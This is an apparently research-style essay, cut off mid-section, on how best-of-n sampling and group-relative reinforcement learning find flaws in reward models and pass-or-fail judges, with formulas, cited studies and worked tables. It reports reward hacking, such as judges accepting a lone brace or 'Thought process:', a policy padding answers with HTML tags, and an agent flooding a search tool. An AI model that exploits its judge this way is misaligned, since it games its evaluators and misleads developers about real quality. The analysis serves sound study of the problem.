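# Finding a judge's weaknesses by selection alone, without a reward gradient

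## The claim that a judge's flaws can be found without a smooth signal

Developers of language models often use a program, called the judge, to score the answers a model writes. The model being scored is called the policy. The judge may be a set of unit tests, a reward model (a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer), or an ordinary language model instructed to mark answers. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to repeat whatever scored well, so the scores determine what it learns. After training, scores can also determine which of several drafts a user sees.

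Judges measure quality imperfectly. Suppose a school uses a program to pass or fail pupils' short answers on photosynthesis. The program is the judge and a pupil is the policy. The program's verdict is the proxy score, which stands in for the gold score, a careful biology teacher's verdict on the answer's real quality. Suppose the program passes many nonsense answers if they contain the word "chlorophyll". The word is then an exploit, meaning an answer, or a feature of answers, that the judge scores above its real quality. If the program passes 30 out of 100 nonsense answers containing the word, its false-positive rate for that pattern is 30%.

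Real judges have flaws at least as crude. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave seven language-model judges worthless answers to 471 mathematics problems. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer on 63% of the problems, and the bare words "Thought process:" on 61%. xVerify accepted each worthless string on at most 0.4% of the problems. Policies do come across flaws like these in training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy that was trained on grade-school mathematics with a small language model as the judge and began to fill its answers with brackets and HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on the test set peaked early.

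Researchers call this reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the term overoptimization for cases where selecting harder on the proxy score makes the gold score fall. They used a large reward model as the gold standard, trained smaller ones on its preferences, and found that as they optimized further against a small one, the gold score first rose and then fell.

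### The argument from slope, and the reply

A common argument holds that finely graded scores make a judge's flaws easier to exploit. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compares a graded reward to being told "warmer" or "colder", whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives only a yes or no. Verma mostly recommends graded rewards because they help a model make progress on a task it cannot yet do. But they also steer the model towards whatever the judge scores highly. Verma's search agent, a model that answers questions by querying a search tool, earned a graded reward for word overlap with the reference answer. This reward got learning started, but the agent also began flooding the tool with calls because the overlap score did not penalize them.

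For learned judges there is a more exact version. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, point out that a continuous score ranks every answer against every other, including answers that are equally good. Asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a model could rightly say Novak Djokovic or Robert Farah. A widely used reward model, Skywork V1, scored the first −1.3 and the second −19.3. Their formal model of such a judge is

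$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + d + \eta(y), \qquad |\eta(y)| < s/2$$

where $u(y)$ is the true quality of answer $y$ as a whole number, $s$ is the score gap between neighbouring levels of quality, $d$ is a constant, and $\eta$ is the judge's error. Since the error never reaches half the gap, a better answer always outscores a worse one, and the judge would look perfect on any benchmark that compares good answers with bad. Among equally good answers, though, $\eta$ alone sets the order. If $\eta$ is spread evenly over its range, the share of equally good pairs whose scores lie within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of each other (in units of $s$) is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$. At a tolerance of a tenth of the gap that comes to 19%, so the judge separates the other 81% for no good reason. And $\eta$ depends on the answer in ways a policy can pick up, which makes it, in their words, "a learnable signal that models can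 exploit".

Viswanathan and colleagues propose rounding the score. A threshold halfway between two levels of quality keeps every real difference and removes $\eta$. The proof is sound, but it assumes a bound on $\eta$ that rules out a wrong answer outscoring a right one. A judge that accepts a lone brace breaks that bound. Skywork V1 breaks it mildly in the Wimbledon example, where it gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer, and a lower score to Farah, a right one. Viswanathan and colleagues also treat Gaussian errors, which have no bound. The rounded score still beats the raw one on their combined measure, though some wrong answers must then land above the threshold. Their case for rounding is therefore strongest when the judge has arbitrary preferences among equally good answers, and much weaker when it accepts wrong answers outright.

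Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) make the claim for pass-or-fail scores without that restriction. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, they reward a model only when nothing in its answer contradicts documents retrieved from the web. They write that this binary reward "inherently resists reward hacking" because changes of style earn no partial credit.

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's flaws through selection alone, without a smooth signal. When many answers are sampled and the ones the judge scores highest are kept, any exploit among those is kept too. If training then makes the kept answers more likely, the next batch will contain more of the exploit. This process uses only the judge's outputs, and it works even if near misses score no better than answers far from the exploit.

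Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply the closest thing to a formal footing for the reply. Their judge gives only 0 or 1. It accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and they treat training as a continuous climb in expected reward. Write $p$ for the probability that the policy's answer passes, and $q$ for the share of wrong answers among those that pass. The reward depends on $p$ alone. Correct answers make up $p(1-q)$ of the output, and that quantity shrinks whenever

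$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

with dots for rates of change. In words: accepted errors take over the pool of passing answers faster than the pool's growth can make up for. A two-valued score does nothing to forbid it.

They split the movement of $q$ into two forces, hack bias and leakage. Hack bias can only push $q$ up, because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. Leakage can push $q$ either way. It raises $q$ when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct ones, and when it is negative enough, it makes $q$ fall. Neither case is visible in the training logs, because the judge's verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were right.

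These equations describe how accepted errors spread once a policy already produces some, but not how the policy first discovers them. Lyu and colleagues point out that training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. They call the rate at which the policy produces a pattern before training its propensity, and they multiply propensity by the false-positive rate to get the pattern's exposure. With accept-or-reject judges, exploitation took hold in 12 of their 36 main runs, which shows that a policy can exploit a judge that gives no smooth signal. But they had planted the patterns in the policy's earlier training data because the policy hardly ever produced them unaided, and the three control runs without planting showed no exploitation.

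### Three things called a gradient

Some of the disagreement is about the word "gradient", which people use for at least three things. A search method can lack one of them while relying on another.

The judge gradient is the derivative of the judge's score with respect to the answer. Computing it requires access to the judge's internals, and it shows which small change to the answer would raise the score most. A graded score only needs many levels, so that better and worse answers can be distinguished by degree. Verma's ramp illustrates this. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise its expected score.

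That the policy gradient can do without the judge gradient follows from an identity that *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such methods, derives for any cost or score function $f$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an answer, $f(x)$ is its score, and $p(x;\theta)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces it. The derivative on the right is of the policy's log-probability. The score is only a number that multiplies this derivative, so it can be just 0 or 1. One samples answers, multiplies each answer's derivative by its score, and averages the results. The survey compares this with the pathwise estimator, which differentiates $f$ itself and so cannot work when $f$ has no derivative.

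Ignoring the slope of $f$ can make estimates noisier, so that more samples are needed for the same accuracy. In the survey's test with quadratic functions, the estimator that uses only the values of $f$ was usually the noisiest of the three compared, although the order changed with other functions.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one the judge scores highest, works without updating parameters, taking derivatives, or even using graded scores. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Their judges gave continuous scores, however, so the result shows that selection can find a judge's flaws without the judge's gradient, but not whether it can do so with coarse scores.

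Group-relative reinforcement learning (GRPO) uses the policy gradient without the judge gradient. It scores several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average, divides by the spread, and reinforces the answers that come out above zero. With a pass-or-fail judge, this works as long as the group contains both passes and fails. When all the answers pass or all fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Verma warns at length about such groups but grants that binary rewards are fine for a model that succeeds some of the time. The reward landscape is just as flat for that model, but the policy gradient still exists because it comes from differences between sampled answers.

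### Resolution and continuity

A smooth signal also combines two properties, high resolution and continuity, and a judge's score can have one without the other. Resolution is the number of distinct values the score can take, from two up to a continuous scale. Continuity means that similar answers get similar scores, so a small improvement raises the score slightly.

| Example judge | Resolution | Continuity | What one small edit to an answer reveals |
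|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests that report pass or fail | Two values | Low: flat, with a jump at the border | Usually nothing |
| A language model that marks essays from 1 to 5 | Five values | Partial: a staircase | Nothing, until the edit tips the mark |
| A reward model whose decimal scores lurch between paraphrases | Continuous scale | Low | A different number, with little hint of where to go next |
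| A reward model whose decimal scores shift slightly with each edit | Continuous scale | High | Whether the edit was warmer or colder |

Search methods use these properties to different degrees. Best-of-n draws each answer independently, so it gains nothing from continuity and works as well with the jagged reward model in the third row as with the smooth one in the fourth. It does benefit from resolution, because finer scores break ties. Under pass/fail scoring, an accepted exploit can only tie with a correct answer, but on a decimal scale it can score higher. Evolutionary search benefits far more from continuity because it makes new candidates by altering the best earlier ones. GRPO is probably between the two, since raising the probability of one answer also raises that of similar answers.

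Rounding a decimal score to pass or fail removes both resolution and most of the continuity. Comparing the two settings can therefore show that smoothness mattered, but not whether the resolution or the continuity was responsible.

### What the searcher gets to see

How much a searcher can learn per query depends on what comes back from the judge. From richest to poorest, the main kinds of feedback are:

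1. The judge gradient, for a searcher who holds the judge's weights.
2. Token probabilities. A language-model judge delivers its verdict as a token, a word or piece of a word, and some interfaces reveal how probable each alternative was. A "fail" with "pass" at 48% is very different news from a "fail" with "pass" at 2%.
3. A numeric score, such as 7 out of 10.
4. A ranking of several answers, without numbers.
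5. Pass or fail.

In work on image classifiers, an attacker looks for a slightly altered picture that the classifier gets wrong. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks partly by whether they use the gradient, the scores, or only the final decision. They note that a defender can block gradient-based attacks fairly easily, for instance by adding parts to the classifier that have no derivative. The classifier's mistakes remain, and this defense doesn't affect an attack that uses only the final decision.

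Attacks need more queries when they see less of the classifier's output. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked one classifier under three levels of access. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all the class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone. The success rate fell from 99.2% with all the probabilities to 90% with the label alone. These figures can support either side, since the label-only attack usually worked but needed more than 200 times as many queries as the attack with all the probabilities.

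### A weak claim and a strong one

The reply to the argument from slope contains two claims. The weak claim is that selection can find a judge's exploits without the judge's gradient. The strong claim is that making the score coarser therefore gives no protection. The strong claim does not follow from the weak one alone. A coarser score might leave every exploit in place but multiply the samples needed to find one, as it did for the image classifier, and a training run has a finite number of samples. It might also remove some exploits. If the pass mark is 0.5, a flourish that lifts an answer from 0.62 to 0.64 adds no reward, though a lone brace that the judge passes as correct still earns as much as before.

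Coarse scores could even do harm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to compression, in which a judge reduces many aspects of quality to a simple score and very different answers end up with the same one. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may both pass. The survey presents this as a hypothesis. It applies to decimal scores too, but a score with two possible values compresses more than one with a hundred. If the finer score put the valid proof a little ahead, rounding to two values could remove that difference.

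Testing the weak claim requires only a case where selection found an exploit without anyone using the judge's internals. Testing the strong claim requires the same judge at two or more resolutions, the same sample budget, and a gold score to measure how much real quality each policy lost. Experiments on coarser scores do not always meet all three conditions. A run that fails to exploit a pass-or-fail judge is also ambiguous, because the policy may have been unable to produce the exploit, or the run may have stopped before it happened to do so.

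## Best-of-n sampling: picking the highest-scored answer

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest form of selection. The policy writes n answers to a prompt independently, and a program picks the highest-scored one, breaking ties at random. The policy's parameters never change, so all n answers come from the same distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the procedure as a random search for high-scoring answers and warns that a larger n may make it easier to find answers that exploit the judge's errors.

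### Only the order of the scores counts

The program only compares scores, so the winner stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling, which never reverses the order of two different scores or makes them equal. For example, if three answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the third still wins if the scores are squared or replaced with 1, 2 and 3. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they rescaled their judges' scores after the experiments, which could not change any best-of-n result.

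Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that best-of-n returns a given answer $y$:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a fresh answer from the policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n answers score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting $F^-(y)^n$, the probability that they all score strictly lower, leaves the probability that $y$ is selected. The formula assumes that no two different answers share a score. The judge's scores affect it only through $F$ and $F^-$, which depend on the order of the scores but not on the size of the gaps between them.

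This is why the score's continuity makes no difference to best-of-n, and its resolution matters only because it affects which answers tie. When answers tie, the same formula gives the probability that the winner has a particular score, and answers with that score win in proportion to how often the policy writes them.

A judge can mislead best-of-n only by putting answers in the wrong order or by failing to order them. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) note in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that if the proxy score is a strictly increasing transform of the true one, best-of-n stays optimal and overoptimization cannot occur. Policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn very slowly even from a judge with a perfect ranking if the judge scores the policy's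 likely answers too close together.

### How far selection moves the policy

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares the distribution of answers after selection, $q$, with the original one, $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. If selection makes every answer it returns exactly ten times likelier, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

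For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and ordinary sampling can be calculated from the answers' ranks. Each answer has a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the top. Before selection, every rank is equally likely. After selection, the winner's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log u$ over winners. The average of $\log u$ for the highest of n draws is $-1/n$, which makes the divergence $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

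Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to exact when the policy rarely produces the same answer twice, as with long texts, but can be far too high otherwise. In their simplest counterexample, the policy has two equally likely answers, one scored 0 and the other 1. At any n, best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, which doubles its probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

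The same reasoning applies to any pass-or-fail judge. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the policy's answers, best-of-n can at most return an accepted answer every time, so the divergence cannot exceed log(1/a). For a judge that accepts 30% of answers, the limit is 1.2 nats. With a judge that gives every answer a distinct score, best-of-n reaches that divergence at n = 8 and exceeds it at larger n. Rounding scores to pass or fail therefore limits how hard best-of-n can select, contrary to the strong claim that coarseness gives no protection. The limit loosens as the judge accepts fewer answers. At 2% acceptance it is 3.9 nats, which best-of-n with a fine-grained judge reaches only at an n of about 130.

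### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the winner's curse, an idea from economics, to best-of-n sampling. In an auction where nobody knows an item's exact worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and so pays too much. Similarly, an answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the judge has overrated it. As the number of answers grows, overrating tends to account for more of the winning score.

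The mildest version needs no exploit at all. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, only

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold score. If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores four points above average is on average two points better. The winner disappoints, but it still improves as n grows. Since Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, independent normal errors could not be the whole explanation. For a fall, the judge's errors must outgrow real quality among the very highest scores, and an exploit that the judge rates above honest work does exactly that.

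Under pass or fail the curse stops growing. An accepted answer has the same expected quality whether it came from five samples or five thousand, because the verdict carries no further information about it. Write $s = 1-(1-a)^n$ for the chance that at least one of the n answers passes. The expected gold score is then

$$s\,G_{\text{pass}} + (1-s)\,G_{\text{fail}}$$

where $G_{\text{pass}}$ and $G_{\text{fail}}$ are the average gold scores of accepted and rejected answers. As n grows, $s$ only rises, so the expected gold score on a given prompt can move in one direction only. If accepted answers are better on average than rejected ones, then more samples never hurt, however many exploits the judge lets through. The rise and fall that defines overoptimization cannot happen on a single prompt. It can still appear in an average over many prompts, if quality climbs quickly on prompts where the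 judge accepts plenty of good answers and sinks slowly on prompts where it accepts a few terrible ones.

### One exploit under three judges

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers to a mathematics problem are wrong but end with a line the judge overrates, such as a confident claim to have checked the result. Three judges score this exploit differently.

A judge with a decimal score might rank the exploit above everything else. Best-of-n then returns it whenever it turns up among the n samples, which has probability

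$$1 - 0.99^n$$

That is 63% at n = 100. This is the simplest form of the weak claim, and the calculation doesn't require near misses to score well or the judge to have a gradient.

Now suppose a pass-or-fail judge accepts the exploit 90% of the time, accepts correct answers 95% of the time, and rejects everything else. If 30% of the policy's answers are correct and 1% use the exploit, accepted correct answers make up 28.5% of all samples and accepted exploits make up 0.9%, which is the exploit's exposure. The exploit's share of the accepted answers is 0.9/29.4, or about 3%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't change that share.

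Correct answers protect against the exploit by outnumbering it among accepted answers. If only 1% of the policy's answers to a hard problem are correct, accepted correct answers fall to 0.95% of samples while accepted exploits stay at 0.9%, so exploits make up 49% of accepted answers. Hard prompts cause similar trouble in training.

A third judge gives decimal scores and ranks the exploit above other wrong answers but below every correct one. With this judge, best-of-n returns the exploit only if the samples include it and no correct answer. The table gives the probability of returning the exploit in each case. For the pass-or-fail judge, that probability includes cases where every sample fails and the program picks one at random, so all the rows begin at 1%.

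| Judge | Correct answers | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal, exploit on top | Any share | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Pass or fail | 30% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Pass or fail | 1% | 1% | 8% | 41% | 49% |
| Decimal, exploit just below correct answers | 30% | 1% | 0.4% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Decimal, exploit just below correct answers | 1% | 1% | 9% | 23% | Under 0.01% |

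Rounding the first judge's scores to pass or fail would cut the exploit's share from 63% to 3% on the easier problem at n = 100. Rounding the third judge's scores would raise the share from almost nothing to 3% in that same setting, and to 49% on the hard problem at n = 1,000. So rounding can help or harm best-of-n, depending on where the exploit ranked before rounding. A developer who has not yet found the exploit does not know which case applies.

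A judge that scores from 1 to 5 is nearly as easy to exploit as one with decimal scores if it gives the exploit a 5 and most correct answers a 4. When n is large, the winner nearly always comes from the answers marked 5, so the exploit's share of winners approaches its share of the 5s.

### The curves of 2022

Most later work starts from measurements that Gao and colleagues made with models of the GPT-3 generation. They replaced costly human labels with a gold-standard reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Each label recorded only which answer in the pair the gold model scored higher. They trained proxy judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, keeping a tenth of the pairs for validation.

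A policy of 1.2 billion parameters then optimized against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ for the gain in gold score, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

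The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the judge. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how well the judge guides the policy at the start, and $\beta$ measures how fast its flaws reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and also falls eventually, but its penalty grows more slowly with distance because of the logarithm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.

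The best-of-n formula was chosen using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested up to n = 60,000, so the test measured how well it predicted results that weren't used to choose it. But using sixty times as many samples only increased $d$, the square root of KL, from 2.4 to 3.2, because KL grows with the logarithm of n.

Gold scores peaked higher with larger judges. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization than the smaller one but overoptimized no more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL is a poor scale for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score.

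### Why the gold score turns down

The 2022 curves show the downturn but don't explain when to expect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers an explanation for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, then $n$ samples contain about $np$ correct answers and $n(1-p)$ wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scored correct answer scores above the highest-scored wrong answer. For large $n$, both scores come from the extreme upper end, or tail, of their distributions. Average scores then hardly matter, and the selected answer comes from the group with the heavier tail.

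The early trend depends on something else. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Combining the early trend with the eventual one gives four phases:

| From n = 1 to n = 2 | As n grows without limit | Typical course of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Approaches 100% | Steady improvement |
| Falls | Approaches 100% | Early loss, late recovery |
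| Rises | Approaches 0% | Improvement, then reward hacking |
| Falls | Approaches 0% | Steady decline |

If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, reward hacking occurs when correct answers have the higher mean, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but wrong answers have the wider spread, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

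Because of the exponential, the crossover n is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. With a gap of 1 between the means, a difference in spread of 0.25 puts the crossover near n = 3,000, while a difference of 0.5 puts it at about 7. A judge can therefore look safe at every n a developer has tried and still fail at a larger one.

Yano and colleagues checked the theory on 2,878 problem-policy pairs, each with 10,000 sampled answers, scored by six recent reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in about 89% of cases, and wrong answers had the wider spread in most settings, which are the conditions for reward hacking. Accuracy rose and then fell in some settings, but levelled off or kept improving in others.

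Other theoretical work finds a similar pattern. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of methods that includes best-of-n, the expected gold score has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates the result because the theorem also allows steady improvement. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan use a linear regression model in place of a language model. They find that error falls steadily with more samples when the judge is close to the truth, but is lowest at a finite number of samples when the judge is far off.

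This applies only to fine-grained judges. Yano and colleagues assume continuous scores, so ties never occur, and Khalaf and colleagues assume a unique score for every answer. A pass-or-fail judge gives all passing answers the same score, so wrong answers can't outscore correct ones that pass. As n grows, accuracy settles at the share of passing answers that are correct, which in the worked example is 97% for the easier problem and 51% for the hard one. It approaches zero only if the judge accepts almost no correct answers.

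### How much data the judge has seen

The height of the peak also depends on how much the judge has learned. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. In their model gold scores follow a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$, the judge learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction $\rho$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With a KL budget of $K$, the gain in gold score satisfies

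$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

The second term comes from the limited number of answers that the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about $2\rho M$ are relevant to the prompt. The best of that many normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2\rho M)}$ above the mean. The data contain no information about the remaining answers, so finding a better one takes luck. Once K exceeds $\log(\rho M)$, further selection cannot reliably find better answers and may select for the judge's errors. Since K for best-of-n is about log n − 1, the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

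Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that comes within a constant factor of the limit using only the ranking of the compared answers.

The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score reached by selecting answers with each judge, using best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. This peak grew almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of training comparisons, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise. More data of the same kind therefore improves a judge slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

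The slowness is better established than the exact form of the law. The evidence for the square root comes from the larger judges. For the smallest judge, plain log M fitted about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The gold scores examined were also somewhat skewed, while the theory assumes a normal distribution. Still, the work gives a reason, which the 2022 curves did not, why a judge trained on more comparisons can withstand more selection before overoptimization begins.

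### Ties in a real judge

These studies used reward models, whose decimal scores seldom tie, but language models that mark answers on a scale often give different answers the same mark. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 mark answers from 0 to 100 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers, each with a reference score that served as the gold score. The judge used only about 20 of the 101 possible marks, and 67% of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt were ties.

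Across the whole dataset, the judge's scores and the reference scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many developers would accept. Most of that agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help best-of-n because it only compares answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the correlation was 0.27. The judge's picks captured 21% of the possible gain, where 0% means matching random picks and 100% means always picking the best answer.

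Landesberg gives an example of how a tie can lower the quality of the chosen answer. Suppose four answers have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the program picks at random, and the quality of its pick averages about 0.74.

The same judge could often tell the tied answers apart when asked to compare them directly. On 7,000 pairs, marking the answers separately produced ties 60% of the time and captured 21% of the possible gain. Asking which answer was better reduced ties to 4% and raised the captured gain to 61%. On the pairs where the marks had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison nearly always gave a verdict and chose the better answer 79% of the time, so the marking scale had hidden much of the judge's ability to distinguish between answers.

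The 61% calls for caution because the pairs included 500 easy ones, in which one answer was deliberately bad, and because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. When Landesberg compared the methods on a full set of four-answer comparisons and accounted for cost, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. Judges also differ widely. On the same 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible gain and Llama-3.3-70B captured 19%.

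Landesberg ran two side experiments on the role of order and ties. The first recalibrated the judges' scores with a curve that never reversed their order. Correlation with the reference scores improved by about 23%, but the captured gain hardly changed, as expected of a procedure that uses only ranks. The second also took account of answer length in the recalibration. This broke many ties and raised the captured gain by 2.6 percentage points, but when two answers' scores differed, the higher-scored answer was the better one less often than before. It is easy to make scores finer by adding detail that may not reflect quality, and a policy can exploit a preference for length.

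Landesberg measured the quality lost to coarse scores and did not look for exploits. A judge that gives two answers the same score favours neither the better nor the worse one.

### Softer choices and lower scores

Several proposed remedies keep the judge and change how the program uses its scores. Soft best-of-n draws the n answers as before but then picks one at random, with higher-scored answers more likely to win. Answer $i$ with score $r_i$ wins with probability

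$$\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta r_j}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ every answer is equally likely to win, and as $\beta$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Researchers call this smoothing, which is confusing here because it softens only the choice among answers and leaves the judge's scores as jagged or coarse as they were.

As n grows with $\beta$ fixed, soft best-of-n approaches a limiting distribution in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and normalized. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the expected score comes within a relative error of order 1/n of its value in that limit. The limit also protects against rare exploits. Suppose the exploit from the worked example scores 1, every other answer scores 0.5, and $\beta = 4$. The exploit's weight is then 7.4 times that of any other answer, so its share rises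 from 1% to only about 7%, whereas under ordinary best-of-n it would approach 100%. Soft best-of-n also limits how much the share of excellent answers can rise. Because its weights depend on the size of the gaps between scores, rescaling the scores changes how often each answer is chosen, which does not happen with ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian and colleagues find that softening helps most when the judge is poor. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method for choosing $\beta$ or n, but it needs a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores. Yano and colleagues do without gold scores by fitting two bell curves to the judge's scores, treating the one with the higher average as the correct answers, and stopping once the estimated crossover has passed. On problems where reward hacking occurs, their method beat ordinary best-of-n with fewer samples. Where the judge scores wrong answers higher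 on average, the method mistakes the wrong answers for the correct ones.

Pessimism lowers the judge's scores for unusual answers, where they are least reliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu et al. (2026) train a second model to make predictions about typical answers, then subtract from an answer's score when the model's predictions about it are badly wrong. This penalty substantially reduced reward hacking in their experiments. It should be large for a lone opening brace, which looks nothing like a typical solution, but an exploit that resembles ordinary work, such as a fluent but false proof, would probably keep its high score.

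### What the policy never writes

Best-of-n can only return one of the n answers it samples. It therefore cannot find an exploit that the policy never writes, and it can multiply the probability of any other answer by at most n, whatever scores the judge gives. An exploit that the policy writes once in a million answers has at most a 0.1% chance of being returned at n = 1,000. Even at n = 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, it would appear among the samples only about 6% of the time. A 95% chance of sampling it at least once requires about three million samples.

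Best-of-n can find an exploit only if the policy samples it, so how likely the policy is to produce the exploit matters as much as the judge's flaw. If a judge accepts a lone brace on 63% of problems but the policy always writes out full solutions, best-of-n will never find that flaw. Making the score smoother or coarser would not change this. If the policy writes something close to the exploit and the judge scores it well, best-of-n may return that answer, but the high score does not affect how later samples are drawn.

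## Group-relative reinforcement learning: repeated selection on pass or fail

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning changes the policy after every batch, so an answer that happens to score well in one batch makes similar answers more common in the next. Group-relative reinforcement learning (GRPO) can do this even with a judge that only passes or fails answers.

### One training step

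A GRPO step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $n$ answers and the judge scores them. The training program then turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Answers that score above the mean get positive advantages, and those that score below it get negative ones.

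Finally, the program adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

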